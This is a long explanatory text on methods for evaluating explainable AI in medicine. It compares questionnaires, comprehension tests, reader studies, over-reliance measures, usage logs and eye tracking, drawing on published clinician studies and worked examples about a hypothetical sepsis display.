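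Scores on the causability scale are easy to misread. The lowest possible score is 0.20, because someone who strongly disagrees with every statement still gets ten points, and someone who is neutral about every statement scores 0.60. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) treats 0.68 as the average score. That figure comes from the older usability scale, where scores above 68 out of 100 are above average. The two scales convert answers to scores differently, so answers that earn 68 on the usability scale would earn about 0.74 on the causability scale. The paper also infers from participants' ratings that they generally understood the model's outputs well, but those ratings are self-reported.

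The usability scale mixes favourable statements with unfavourable ones, such as finding the system cumbersome, whereas agreeing with any statement in the causability scale raises the score. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) notes that the designers of both scales put brevity ahead of validity, and offers a more carefully tested alternative that measures how well people understand each input to a model. This would help a hospital spot obscure inputs before putting them on a screen, but it wouldn't help much with lactate, which intensive care doctors know very well.

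The item "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality" is particularly awkward for displays like the sepsis one. Agreeing may be fair for the heart disease calculator, because smoking and high blood pressure do cause heart disease. But a doctor who agrees about the sepsis display has probably made the mistake about lactate, and agreeing raises the score.

### Trust and distrust

The most common questionnaire about trust in AI comes from a 2000 paper by Jian, Bisantz and Drury on automated systems in general. A typical item is "The system provides security." Researchers often reverse the scores on the negative items and add everything into a single trust score, assuming that distrust is the opposite of trust.

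*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Brühlmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 1,485 people watched and rated interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. Their answers fell into two factors, trust and distrust, rather than one. On a single scale, a nurse who finds the sepsis alert dependable but stays wary because it once missed a patient could get the same middling total as a nurse with no opinion. The researchers argue for measuring trust and distrust separately. An alternative explanation for the two factors is that people respond differently to negatively worded statements, but two scores would be more informative in either case.

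Researchers who adapt the questionnaire can also change what it measures. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) applies the security item to the explanation instead of the system, and leaves the item out of the final form. This matters because a doctor may trust a model with a good track record and still find its explanations useless. A higher score also isn't always better, because a doctor who fully trusts a wrong prediction will score well.

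### Questions written for one study

Most researchers don't use any of these scales. Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, reviewed 73 studies from medicine and other fields and found that only 19 used an evaluation framework that another study in the review also used. They excluded studies of heatmaps and studies without a comparison, so the figure doesn't cover all research on explanations. Even studies that shared a framework applied it differently. A hospital therefore can't compare results across papers to see which kind of explanation clinicians find clearest.

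Writing new questions is sometimes right, because a general scale has no questions about specific details of an explanation, such as the minus sign beside a normal temperature. But researchers rarely find out whether a new question works before they report the answers.

In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports that explained a model's heartbeat classifications, and 11 agreed that the report "increases trust". All 12 saw the same reports, so the study had no comparison group without explanations. The survey statement also mentioned only an increase in trust. A better design would ask one group to rate their trust in the prediction alone and another to rate it with the report, and the researchers would then compare the ratings. The paper fairly describes the survey as early feedback, not clinical validation.

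*Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification* reports even higher ratings. Nine laboratory staff looked at 18 images of blood cells and said whether the model's explanation matched their own reasoning. Average agreement was 96.9%, which works out at 157 of 162 answers, 30 of them only "somewhat agree". The explanations may be excellent, but agreement that high leaves almost no room for a better version to score higher, so the same question could not show whether the next design was an improvement. The question also measures whether the model's reasoning seems to match that of the staff, and they can see a match even when they misunderstand the explanation.

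In very small groups, one person's answer can change the average a lot. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians rated the SHAP charts, and their mean score on one item was 4.60, with a standard deviation of 0.55. The only ratings that fit are three 5s and two 4s. If one of the 5s had been a 3, the mean would have been 4.20. Small groups are common even though questionnaires are easy to distribute. Gambetti and colleagues reviewed evaluations that used surveys, interviews and other methods, and found that the typical number of clinicians was below 25.

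Researchers can reduce clustering at the top of a scale by writing statements that are harder to agree with. Most doctors would agree that the sepsis display is clear, but fewer would agree that they could explain to a colleague why a normal temperature lowers the risk. Researchers can also replace agreement with a choice, such as how many of the four figures the doctor could explain, because some people tend to agree with any statement.

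### Four explanations of a predicted death

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, used a survey for what surveys should do best, which is to compare kinds of explanation. Their model read the notes that doctors write when patients enter intensive care and predicted whether each patient would die in hospital. The 32 participants each saw four kinds of explanation in random order:

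- coloured words that most affected the prediction, found by a feature attribution method called LIME, which removes words from the note and records how the prediction changes
- coloured words with the highest "attention weights", numbers inside the model that determine how strongly it draws on each word
- the three most similar past patients whose outcome matched the prediction
- a written rationale by the language model GPT-4, with the top three reasons for and against the predicted outcome

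Participants rated how understandable, reasonable and useful each of the four explanations was, commented in their own words, and then ranked them. Fifteen preferred the written rationale and 12 preferred LIME. Nobody rated the rationale negatively on understandability or reasonableness. Attention highlights did worst on both, and 21 people complained that the highlights were irrelevant, since they often marked words like "of" and "with". The comments took only a text box to collect and made the ratings much more useful to a developer.

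The difference between first and second place is weak evidence of a real preference. If clinicians liked the two equally, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 12 would happen about 70% of the time. Clinicians' dislike of attention highlights is much clearer.

The participants were also unusual. Hou and Wang recruited them through Upwork, a website for freelance work, and paid them $15 to $25 an hour. Nurses made up 78% of the group and doctors only 9%, so the survey mainly shows what nurses who freelance online prefer.

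A greater problem is that the winning explanation may not have given the mortality model's reasons. GPT-4 received the patient's note and the predicted outcome and had to give reasons for and against that outcome, without access to how the model had reached its prediction. Fifteen participants called the rationales accurate, but in the researchers' analysis "accurate" meant that an explanation matched what clinicians expected. The survey shows that participants liked the rationales and felt they understood them, but it can't show whether they understood the model.

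The researchers also checked the examples beforehand to remove obviously wrong or irrelevant information, which keeps one bad example from lowering the ratings of a good method. But language models sometimes invent facts, so clinicians might give lower ratings after a month of unfiltered rationales. Hou and Wang plan to study whether clinicians can use explanations to catch invented facts.

A similar caution applies to *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* (2026), in which clinicians chose a SHAP heatmap as the most useful display for decisions about putting patients on a ventilator. That preference helps a developer choose between otherwise equally good designs, but it is a poor reason to choose a design that more people misread.

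### With and without an explanation

Ranking four explanations can't show whether any of them is better than no explanation, so researchers also need ratings of the prediction alone. In an earlier study, *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), clinicians rated a model's output with and without an explanation. Adding the explanation did not significantly change their satisfaction, their trust or how well they felt they understood the recommendation. The result closest to significance was a slight increase in how helpful clinicians found the tool when they were unsure what to do (p = 0.056).

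Explanations may still make a difference. The correlations in the paper imply a sample of about 23 people, and a study that small can easily miss a moderate improvement. On three questions, 57% to 74% of participants had already responded positively to the output alone, so their ratings had little room to rise. The survey did find that less experienced clinicians tended to rate the tool as more helpful, with a correlation of −0.48 between expertise and helpfulness. Interviewers would have struggled to detect that pattern without asking everyone the same question.

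Clinical surveys could borrow two features of the well-being study. After rating an explanation, participants answered simple questions about its contents, such as whether it included a chart, so the researchers could tell whether people had noticed the differences between versions. The researchers also accounted for how far the model's prediction was from each person's measured well-being, because people may blame an explanation for a prediction they think is wrong. In a survey about the sepsis display, doctors could estimate the risk themselves before seeing the 34%. A low rating from a doctor who had estimated 5% may reflect disagreement with the prediction.

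### Two doctors and the same five out of five

Suppose two doctors honestly fill in a questionnaire about the sepsis display, with items taken from the published scales. The first has made the mistake about lactate. The second reads the +12 correctly and has noticed that the display doesn't describe the reference group.

| Item (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Doctor who misreads the +12 | Doctor who reads it correctly |
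|---|---|---|
| I understand this explanation | 5 | 4 |
| It helped me to understand causality | 5 | 1 |
| It tells me how to use the tool | 5 | 3 |
| It lets me judge when to trust the tool | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 10 |

The first doctor gives the top rating because the display makes sense to her: it names a problem and seems to tell her what to do about it. The second doctor gives lower ratings because he has noticed what is missing. He might well have given the first item a 5 too, and then their answers to that item would not differ. Judged by the whole questionnaire, the first doctor appears to understand the display nearly twice as well as the second, although she would give a pointless drug.

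The usual reliability check, Cronbach's alpha, would not reveal this problem. If half of a large sample answered like the first doctor and half like the second, alpha for these four items would be 0.92. To tell the two doctors apart, the researcher needs to add a question about lactate that has a right answer.

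## Decision tests and usage records: the case for measuring what clinicians do

A doctor who misreads the sepsis display and would prescribe a pointless drug can rate the display higher than a colleague who reads it correctly. Some researchers therefore hold that clinicians understand an explanation only if they can answer questions about it correctly, and use it only if it changes their decisions.

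Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, treat medical AI like a new drug and describe four phases of testing. In the first, the only phase without clinicians, researchers measure the model's accuracy on its own. In the second, they test whether it helps clinicians with simulated cases. The third is a large randomised trial in real care, and the fourth is monitoring after the tool goes on sale.

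### Questions with right answers

A comprehension test measures tested understanding, as opposed to perceived understanding. Good questions offer the expected mistakes as options. For the sepsis display, a researcher could ask what would happen to the patient's real risk of sepsis if a drug lowered her lactate to the average and changed nothing else:

- it would fall by 12 percentage points
- it would fall by 14 percentage points
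- it would not change
- the display doesn't show this

The last answer is right. The second describes what the model's output would do, which is a different question.

Suppose 40 of 100 doctors choose the last answer. Some of them will have guessed. If every doctor either knew the answer or picked one of the four at random, the share who knew, k, has to satisfy

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.40

so k is 0.20, and only 20 of the 40 knew. The wrong answers are worth counting too. Random guessers would spread them evenly, about 20 on each wrong option. If 45 of the 60 doctors who got it wrong chose "12 percentage points", they probably weren't guessing, so the formula no longer applies and the developer has a misreading to fix.

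Easy questions can hide the problem, as they may have done in the ventilator study. Doctors can learn from harder questions, much as they can from interruptions in a think-aloud session. Their scores therefore show what they can do when asked, which may be more than they do on a night shift.

### Predicting the model's next output

In forward simulation, clinicians predict the model's output. This tests whether they understand the model, provided the patient is new to them. The researcher shows a doctor several patients with the model's predictions and explanations, then hides the prediction for the next patient and asks the doctor to estimate it.

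Suppose a patient matches the one in the sepsis example except that her blood pressure is average. A doctor who treats each attribution as a fixed amount will subtract the 8 points for blood pressure from 34% and answer 26%. The invented model would return 24%, because lactate adds only 10 points when blood pressure isn't low. A two-point difference hardly matters at the bedside, so it is probably better to ask for a risk category than an exact figure.

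The most useful questions are about patients on whom the model fails. For example, a question could describe a patient whose lactate rises on adrenaline while he is otherwise improving, and ask whether the model would give him a higher risk because of the lactate. It would, because the model has no information about the adrenaline. A doctor who expects the model to account for the drug may trust its score when they shouldn't.

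A second group of doctors should make the same predictions after seeing the model's outputs for the earlier patients without explanations. Any doctor can guess that high lactate and low blood pressure will produce a high score, so the explanations can account only for the difference in accuracy between the two groups.

### No AI, AI alone, and AI with an explanation

A clinician who passes both kinds of test may still make the same decisions as before. Researchers measure decisions with reader studies, in which clinicians assess scans or cases with known answers under different conditions. A reader study of an AI explanation needs at least three conditions: no AI, the AI's prediction alone, and the prediction with its explanation.

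Jin and colleagues ran such a study with 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them residents. Each received 25 MRI scans of gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and had to classify each tumour as either lower-grade or a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade. For each scan, the neurosurgeons gave their own answer, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer, then saw a heatmap and could change it again. The researchers had compared 16 ways of making the heatmap and picked the one most faithful to the model's workings.

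Average accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and heatmap. The gain from the prediction was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the further gain from the heatmap was not (p = 0.35). The AI alone scored 88.0%, so doctors using it did no better than the AI by itself. Without the prediction-only condition, the whole six-point gain would have appeared to come from "explainable AI", although the prediction alone accounted for more than five of those points.

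Even careful reviewers can easily credit explanations with gains that came from the AI's answers. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, cover 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They report a positive effect in 23 (68%) of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions. One of their examples is the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, but they later note that the heatmap added no significant improvement, so the 68% probably includes other such gains.

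The middle condition can even reverse a result. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, had 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. They read ten images without AI and ten with each of four displays:

| Display | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 74% |
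| Answer and probabilities | 74% |
| Answer, probabilities and tumour location | 66% |
| All of these, with high- and low-confidence areas marked | 67% |

Clinicians were significantly more accurate with any of the displays than without AI, so comparing only the most detailed display with no AI would have suggested that the explanation helped. But the two displays that showed the tumour's location lowered accuracy by about seven points compared with showing the AI's answer alone. Clinicians also found the most detailed display harder to understand.

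I would be cautious about blaming the location display for all of this.

The displays always came in the same order, so clinicians had already read 30 images by the time they saw a tumour's location, and they may have been tired. Rezaeian and colleagues also give accuracy for each diagnosis but not separately for correct and incorrect advice, so we can't tell whether the extra detail made clinicians doubt correct advice or accept incorrect advice.

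### Why some of the advice has to be wrong

If the AI is right about every case in a study, the best strategy is to agree with it every time, and an explanation that encourages blind agreement will look excellent. Researchers need cases with wrong advice to find out whether clinicians notice. They can then calculate two rates:

over-reliance rate = cases where the clinician followed wrong advice ÷ cases where the advice was wrong

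under-reliance rate = cases where the clinician rejected right advice ÷ cases where the advice was right

Suppose doctors make 100 yes-or-no decisions with each of two displays, and the AI is right in 80 of them.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 76 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Followed wrong advice | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 15% |
| Over-reliance rate | 60% | 20% |
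| Correct decisions | 84 | 84 |

Doctors are equally accurate with both displays, but with display A they accept most of the AI's mistakes. If the rates at which they accept correct and incorrect advice stayed the same and the AI were right in 95 cases out of 100, they would make about 92 correct decisions with display A and 85 with display B. If the AI were right in only 60, perhaps because a hospital's patients differed from those in the training data, they would make about 73 correct decisions with display A and 83 with display B. Researchers choose how many cases with wrong AI advice to include, so they can unintentionally affect which display does better. Reporting both acceptance rates lets a hospital recalculate the results with its own figures.

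Doctors also make some of the AI's mistakes without its help, so the rates need a baseline. Jin and colleagues' published counts provide one.

| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same wrong answer as the AI (89 readings) | 39 (44%) | 47 (53%) | 46 (52%) |
| Gave a wrong answer when the AI was right (670 readings) | 94 (14%) | 58 (9%) | 54 (8%) |

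The neurosurgeons seem more prone to rejecting correct AI advice than to accepting wrong advice. When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer in 8 of 50 readings. When they were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched in only 36 of 94. The heatmap prompted 13 further changes, nine of them correct.

However, those 89 readings come from only three scans, because the AI misgraded three of the 25. Jin and colleagues also question the official grade of one of those three. Three mistakes are too few to show whether a heatmap helps doctors catch AI mistakes in general. The fixed order lets researchers trace every change of mind, but doctors who have already answered twice may be reluctant to change again, which would hide some of the heatmap's effect.

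Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested wrong advice on a larger scale, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants worked through vignettes (written or simulated patient cases), each describing someone with acute respiratory failure and including a chest X-ray. They judged how likely each of three diseases was to be the cause. They had no AI for two vignettes. For six others, the researchers randomly assigned them to see either predictions alone or predictions with image-based explanations. Three of those six used a deliberately biased model. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows how much it changed with AI.

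| | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations recovered about two of the 11 points that clinicians had lost, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a modest benefit is possible. Even a 7.2-point gain would have left clinicians doing worse than with no AI.

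Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with added numbers reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. They also report two small studies, with 16 and 10 clinicians, in which explanations did help. In one, doctors saw similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, they saw the evidence for and against a diagnosis. Both designs make doctors compare possibilities, which may keep them from accepting an answer without question, but this needs testing in a larger study.

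### Written reasons from a language model

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose the same 20 published cases from a short description and scans. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a 2023 model that newer ones have since surpassed. The first was a best guess with little or no reasoning, the second a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third a step-by-step account of the reasoning behind one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the output.

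| | Best guess | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first answer was right | 15 of 20 cases | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, so a questionnaire would not have shown the differences.

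The list of five diagnoses led to the most over-reliance. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything that isn't on it. That is plausible, even though doctors learn to write such lists to avoid settling on one answer too soon.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists tell GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones. The figures support this in the comparison with the list of five diagnoses, but much less in the comparison with the best guess, because the step-by-step and best-guess groups followed wrong diagnoses about equally often. Some of the advantage probably came from GPT-4 being right about one more case when it reasoned step by step. The step-by-step group still did better after the researchers adjusted for GPT-4's correctness, but the advantage was no longer significant when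 they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. That check also removes the cases where the formats differed most, so it doesn't settle the question. A future trial could give every group the same diagnoses, right and wrong, and vary only the reasons.

### Shuffled explanations and lost minutes

An explanation might also affect doctors just by being there, since a chart can make any prediction look more authoritative. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* includes a test of this. Doctors chose an insulin dose on their own, then with the AI's suggested dose, and then with the suggested dose and an explanation. In ten cases, the researchers made a fake explanation by shuffling the contributions among the inputs. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to make clinical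 sense, and the doctors did not know about the shuffling.

Shuffling the values in the sepsis display might put the +12 beside normal temperature and the −3 beside lactate. If doctors made equally good decisions with this version and were equally confident, they could hardly be using the values in the chart. If a doctor objected to the shuffled values, that would show they had at least read the chart.

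Reader studies can also record how long decisions take. In the breast imaging study, clinicians took significantly longer with the most detailed display than with the bare answer. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) investigates decision time among ophthalmologists, along with accuracy and how explanations fit into their work. Time matters even when accuracy doesn't change. An explanation that adds half a minute per patient takes up 20 minutes in a clinic with 40 patients, and a hospital would want some benefit that justifies the extra time.

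### From mock cases to hospitals

All of these experiments used mock cases, and we can't be sure whether that exaggerates or understates over-reliance. The neurosurgeons saw only MRI scans, with no patient or medical history, and received a $50 gift card. Someone responsible for a real patient may think harder than a volunteer. But participants may also be more alert, because they know that researchers are watching and may suspect that some of the advice is wrong. On a ward, doctors could get used to agreeing with an AI that has been right for weeks.

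Only four of the 51 imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed took place during real or nearly real patient care. In one, Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) gave 45 emergency physicians an AI's readings of chest X-rays for COVID-19 pneumonia, with heatmaps, during their normal work. According to the review, the model was accurate but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. The review doesn't report how often the AI disagreed with them, and if it rarely did, they would have had little reason to change their diagnoses. Another of the four, on narrowed neck arteries, reported significantly better diagnosis across three centres.

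Studies in real hospitals do not always test clinicians' decisions. Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied AI explanations of fetal growth scans with 46 clinicians at six hospitals. The explanations were concept-based, meaning they described the AI's output in terms clinicians already use, such as anatomical landmarks and image quality. According to Ud Din and colleagues, clinicians judged the explanations that outlined the anatomy useful in 72.4% of cases. This study measured opinions in a realistic setting, whereas Jabbour and colleagues measured decisions about mock cases. None of the 51 studies measured whether explanations made patients any better off.

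### What 82 nurses looked at

Once a tool is in use, its software can record whether people open the explanations. Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, followed 156 nurses at a hospital in Taiwan for six months before and six months after the hospital introduced an AI system for planning shifts. The system handled staffing, not patient care, but it came with SHAP explanations, and every nurse had an hour's training in using the system and reading them.

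By the third month, 148 of the nurses had adopted the system, and 82 (53%) regularly viewed the explanations. In a survey, 122 said that the explanations helped them understand their shifts, so at least 40 of those nurses were not regular viewers. They may have found one look enough, or they may have answered out of politeness.

Shia and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how often nurses viewed the explanations, not whether they interpreted them correctly. A comprehension test would have been particularly useful because the SHAP values came from a model that predicts how much work a nurse can take on, while a separate program assigned the shifts by balancing staffing rules, fairness and preferences. A nurse could easily take the chart as the full reason for a Tuesday night shift. A hundred nurses said that the explanations helped them find ways to improve their scheduling priority.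 Some may have been right, but others may have wrongly assumed that changing a feature the model used would change the outcome, as a doctor might with lactate.

Nurses who viewed the explanations more often were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46), though satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look at them. Shia and colleagues also argue that the system would probably not have lasted without the explanations. Their study can't show this, because no nurses used the system without them. A hospital could test the claim by hiding the explanations on some randomly chosen wards for a few months.

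Researchers can also use eye tracking to record attention more closely. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. This is worrying because explanations should matter most when the advice is unsafe. But records of viewing can't establish that clinicians used an explanation. If a doctor opened the sepsis explanation for 11 seconds and ordered antibiotics 15 minutes later, the order may have had nothing to do with the explanation.

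### An effect without its cause

Qualitative researchers reply that decision tests can show whether there is an effect without showing why. The emergency physicians who kept their diagnoses may have distrusted the AI, ignored the heatmaps, or already been sure. Developers would need to respond differently in each case, but the unchanged diagnoses would look the same.

Jabbour explained her result in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* by saying that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. She may well be right, but clinicians could also understand a heatmap perfectly and still find nothing in it that exposes the bias. Accuracy figures don't distinguish between these two causes.

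Jin and colleagues partly answered this objection by interviewing five of the neurosurgeons and collecting written comments. The heatmaps showed where the model had found something but not what it had found or why it mattered. One neurosurgeon couldn't tell why a heatmap had marked one area and left out another that seemed to show the same dead tissue. Another wanted to know why areas outside the tumour lit up. A developer who saw only the accuracy figures might have dropped the heatmap, but the comments suggested adding a description of each highlighted area.

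Advocates of decision tests can answer that the neurosurgeons' reasons may be as unreliable as the shoppers' reasons for choosing stockings. They would build the version with descriptions and test it against the old one. This is the right way to check a cause, but researchers first need a possible cause to test, and the accuracy figures did not provide one.

A decision test also covers only the decisions that researchers score. Suppose two doctors look at the sepsis display and both order blood cultures and antibiotics, but one also plans to give a drug later that night to lower the lactate. If the study scores only the first hour's orders, both get full marks, and the researchers learn about the drug only if they ask about the rest of the plan.

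## Do clinicians' own reports match their understanding and decisions?

Think-aloud studies, interviews, focus groups and most surveys depend on what clinicians say about themselves. If a doctor thinks she understood the sepsis display when she misread it, or thinks she ignored the 34% figure when it changed her mind, her honest answer will mislead the researcher. Nisbett and Wilson's study is the classic warning about this problem, but it tested shoppers judging stockings, not clinicians. The best evidence comes from the few studies that collected both self-reports and objective measures from the same clinicians.

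### Overrating and misranking

People can overrate their understanding, and their ratings may also not show who understands more. Suppose four doctors at each of two hospitals predict how many of five questions about the sepsis display they will answer correctly, and then take the test.

| | Expected scores | Actual scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 3, 2, 2, 1 |
| Hospital 2 | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 3, 4 |

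At Hospital 1, every doctor expects to answer two more questions correctly than she does, but the doctors who expect the highest scores do get them. The correlation between expected and actual scores is therefore 1, and a researcher who reported only the correlation would miss the overrating. At Hospital 2, the average expected score equals the average actual score, but the most confident doctor does worst.

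Researchers can measure how much clinicians overrate their understanding only if they put self-ratings and quiz results on the same scale. A rating of 4 out of 5 for "I understand this explanation" doesn't correspond to a particular quiz score, so they need a rule for comparing the two, such as counting the clinicians who agree with the statement but then answer wrongly.

### Twenty-seven clinicians and AI eye scans

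Some cancer drugs harm the eye, and AI can look for the damage on optical coherence tomography scans, which show the retina in cross-section. In *Translating the machine*, Wysocki, Mak and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 clinicians about the output of these systems: 10 ophthalmic specialists, 10 ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists. One investigator ran all the interviews. Participants first heard an introduction to the main ideas of AI and some realistic patient scenarios, then answered Likert questions about AI analyses of scans.

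Ud Din and colleagues, who include the study in their review of medical imaging, report that the clinicians often rated their understanding higher than their actual comprehension, which varied significantly across six types of output. This is the most direct evidence that clinicians' perceived and tested understanding differ. The introduction may have contributed to the gap if it gave participants more confidence than knowledge. But participants generally agreed that they didn't know enough about working with AI and wanted training, so they may have judged their general knowledge of AI more accurately than their reading of a particular screen.

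Clinicians' reports of trust were more accurate. When the AI's output matched expert opinion, explanations increased trust. In complex scenarios where the AI was wrong, explanations rightly lowered experienced clinicians' trust, while less experienced clinicians gave mixed answers. Researchers who dismissed all ratings would miss the experienced clinicians' warning. However, Wysocki and colleagues measured stated trust, so we can't tell whether these clinicians would have overruled the AI with a real patient.

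Ud Din and colleagues describe all 27 participants as ophthalmologists, but seven were oncologists, who are unlikely to read retinal scans routinely. If most of the overrating came from those seven, we could conclude little about eye specialists from the finding.

### Ratings and prescriptions

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested whether doctors know what influenced them. It used the AI Clinician, the sepsis system that Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt for their think-aloud study. Eighty-six intensive care doctors chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients on a computer, the first four for practice. The doctors saw either the patient's record alone or the record with one addition, which was what other doctors had prescribed, the AI's suggested doses, or those doses with the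 five factors that counted most toward them. Different doctors saw the same patient in different conditions, so the researchers could measure how much each kind of information changed the dose.

The AI's suggestion changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour on its own and 85 ml an hour with an explanation. The change in vasopressor dose was the same with or without the explanation. Doctors spent about as long on a case with the explanation (83 seconds) as without it (79 seconds).

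Afterwards the doctors rated how useful the explanations had been. Their ratings did not correlate with how closely they had followed the explained advice, and Nagendran and colleagues concluded that self-reports are a doubtful measure of AI explanations. The doctors' enthusiasm for AI, measured beforehand, was hardly better at predicting who would follow the advice.

The evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because an explanation can be useful by showing a doctor that the advice is bad. Several participants said the listed factors did not seem physiologically plausible. A doctor who rejected a dose for that reason would have been right to call the explanation useful, but she would appear in the analysis as someone it had not influenced.

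As a group, the doctors also judged the explanations correctly. They rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness on average, and in the experiment the explanations made no detectable difference. The ratings' only failure was that they did not predict which doctors would follow the explained advice.

Random error may explain part of that failure. A correlation between two imperfect measures comes out weaker than the true one:

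observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the behaviour measure)

Each doctor rated the explanations once and saw them with only a few patients, so neither the rating nor the measure of behaviour can be very reliable. If the true correlation were 0.6, and the reliabilities were 0.6 for the rating and 0.4 for the behaviour, the observed correlation would be about 0.29. With 86 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.21 to reach statistical significance, so the study would probably have detected this one but could easily have missed a weaker one.

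### Ratings and eye movements

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, ran their test in a simulation suite, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. Nineteen intensive care physicians wore glasses that recorded where they looked. They prescribed fluid and vasopressor for each of six patients with sepsis, then saw an AI's suggested doses and four explanations on a large screen, and could change their prescription. The suggested doses were dangerously high or low for two of the patients.

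Physicians' eyes rested on the AI screen clearly more often when the advice was unsafe (962 times on average) than when it was safe (704 times). For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75. Ud Din and colleagues interpret this as no extra attention to the explanations, although physicians looked at them about 25% more when the advice was unsafe. That difference may be due to chance, and the researchers acknowledge that they had too few participants to tell. Each patient's explanations were also identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so studying them longer may have done little to help a physician see what was wrong with a dangerous dose.

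The physicians still weighed the AI's advice. In a companion study, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 cases after seeing the AI's suggestion, and they rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice. They seem to have relied mostly on their own knowledge of sepsis to do this.

Physicians' ratings of usefulness did not correlate with how often they looked at the explanation, for any of the four explanations. This may be because gaze is a poor measure of usefulness. One explanation listed the past cases that had most influenced the AI, mostly in text. Physicians rated it lowest, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. Yet for its size they looked at it the most, 6.1 times as much as chance would predict, compared with 3.3 times for a graphical list of important factors. They may have looked at the text for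 longer because it was hard to read, in which case their low rating was accurate.

Even so, eye tracking can show whether people go back to a chest X-ray to check what the AI has told them. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* argues that neither self-reports nor final decisions can establish this. A radiologist who agrees with the AI after rereading the scan would give the same diagnosis, and perhaps the same rating, as one who agrees without looking.

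### Clinicians who judged correctly

The clearest counter-example is a fetal ultrasound study by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from 65 images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation matched parts of each image to parts of scans from the model's training data. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, then to 14.3 with the explanation, but the second drop was not significant.

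That last average includes some participants who improved with the explanations and others who got worse. Participants who agreed more strongly that the explanations had helped them tended to be the ones whose errors had fallen, with a correlation of −0.74 between agreement and the change in error. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as a participant's experience, predicted who would benefit.

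With only 10 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.9. Only correlations stronger than about 0.63 count as significant in a group that size, so any significant result will look strong.

The design may explain why these ratings matched behaviour better than those in the prescribing study. Nicolson and colleagues asked whether the explanations had helped with the estimates, then measured whether the estimates had improved. Nagendran and colleagues asked whether the explanations were useful, but measured how close clinicians' doses were to the AI's, in a disease for which nobody knows the right dose. We shouldn't expect ratings to agree with behaviour if the two are measures of different things.

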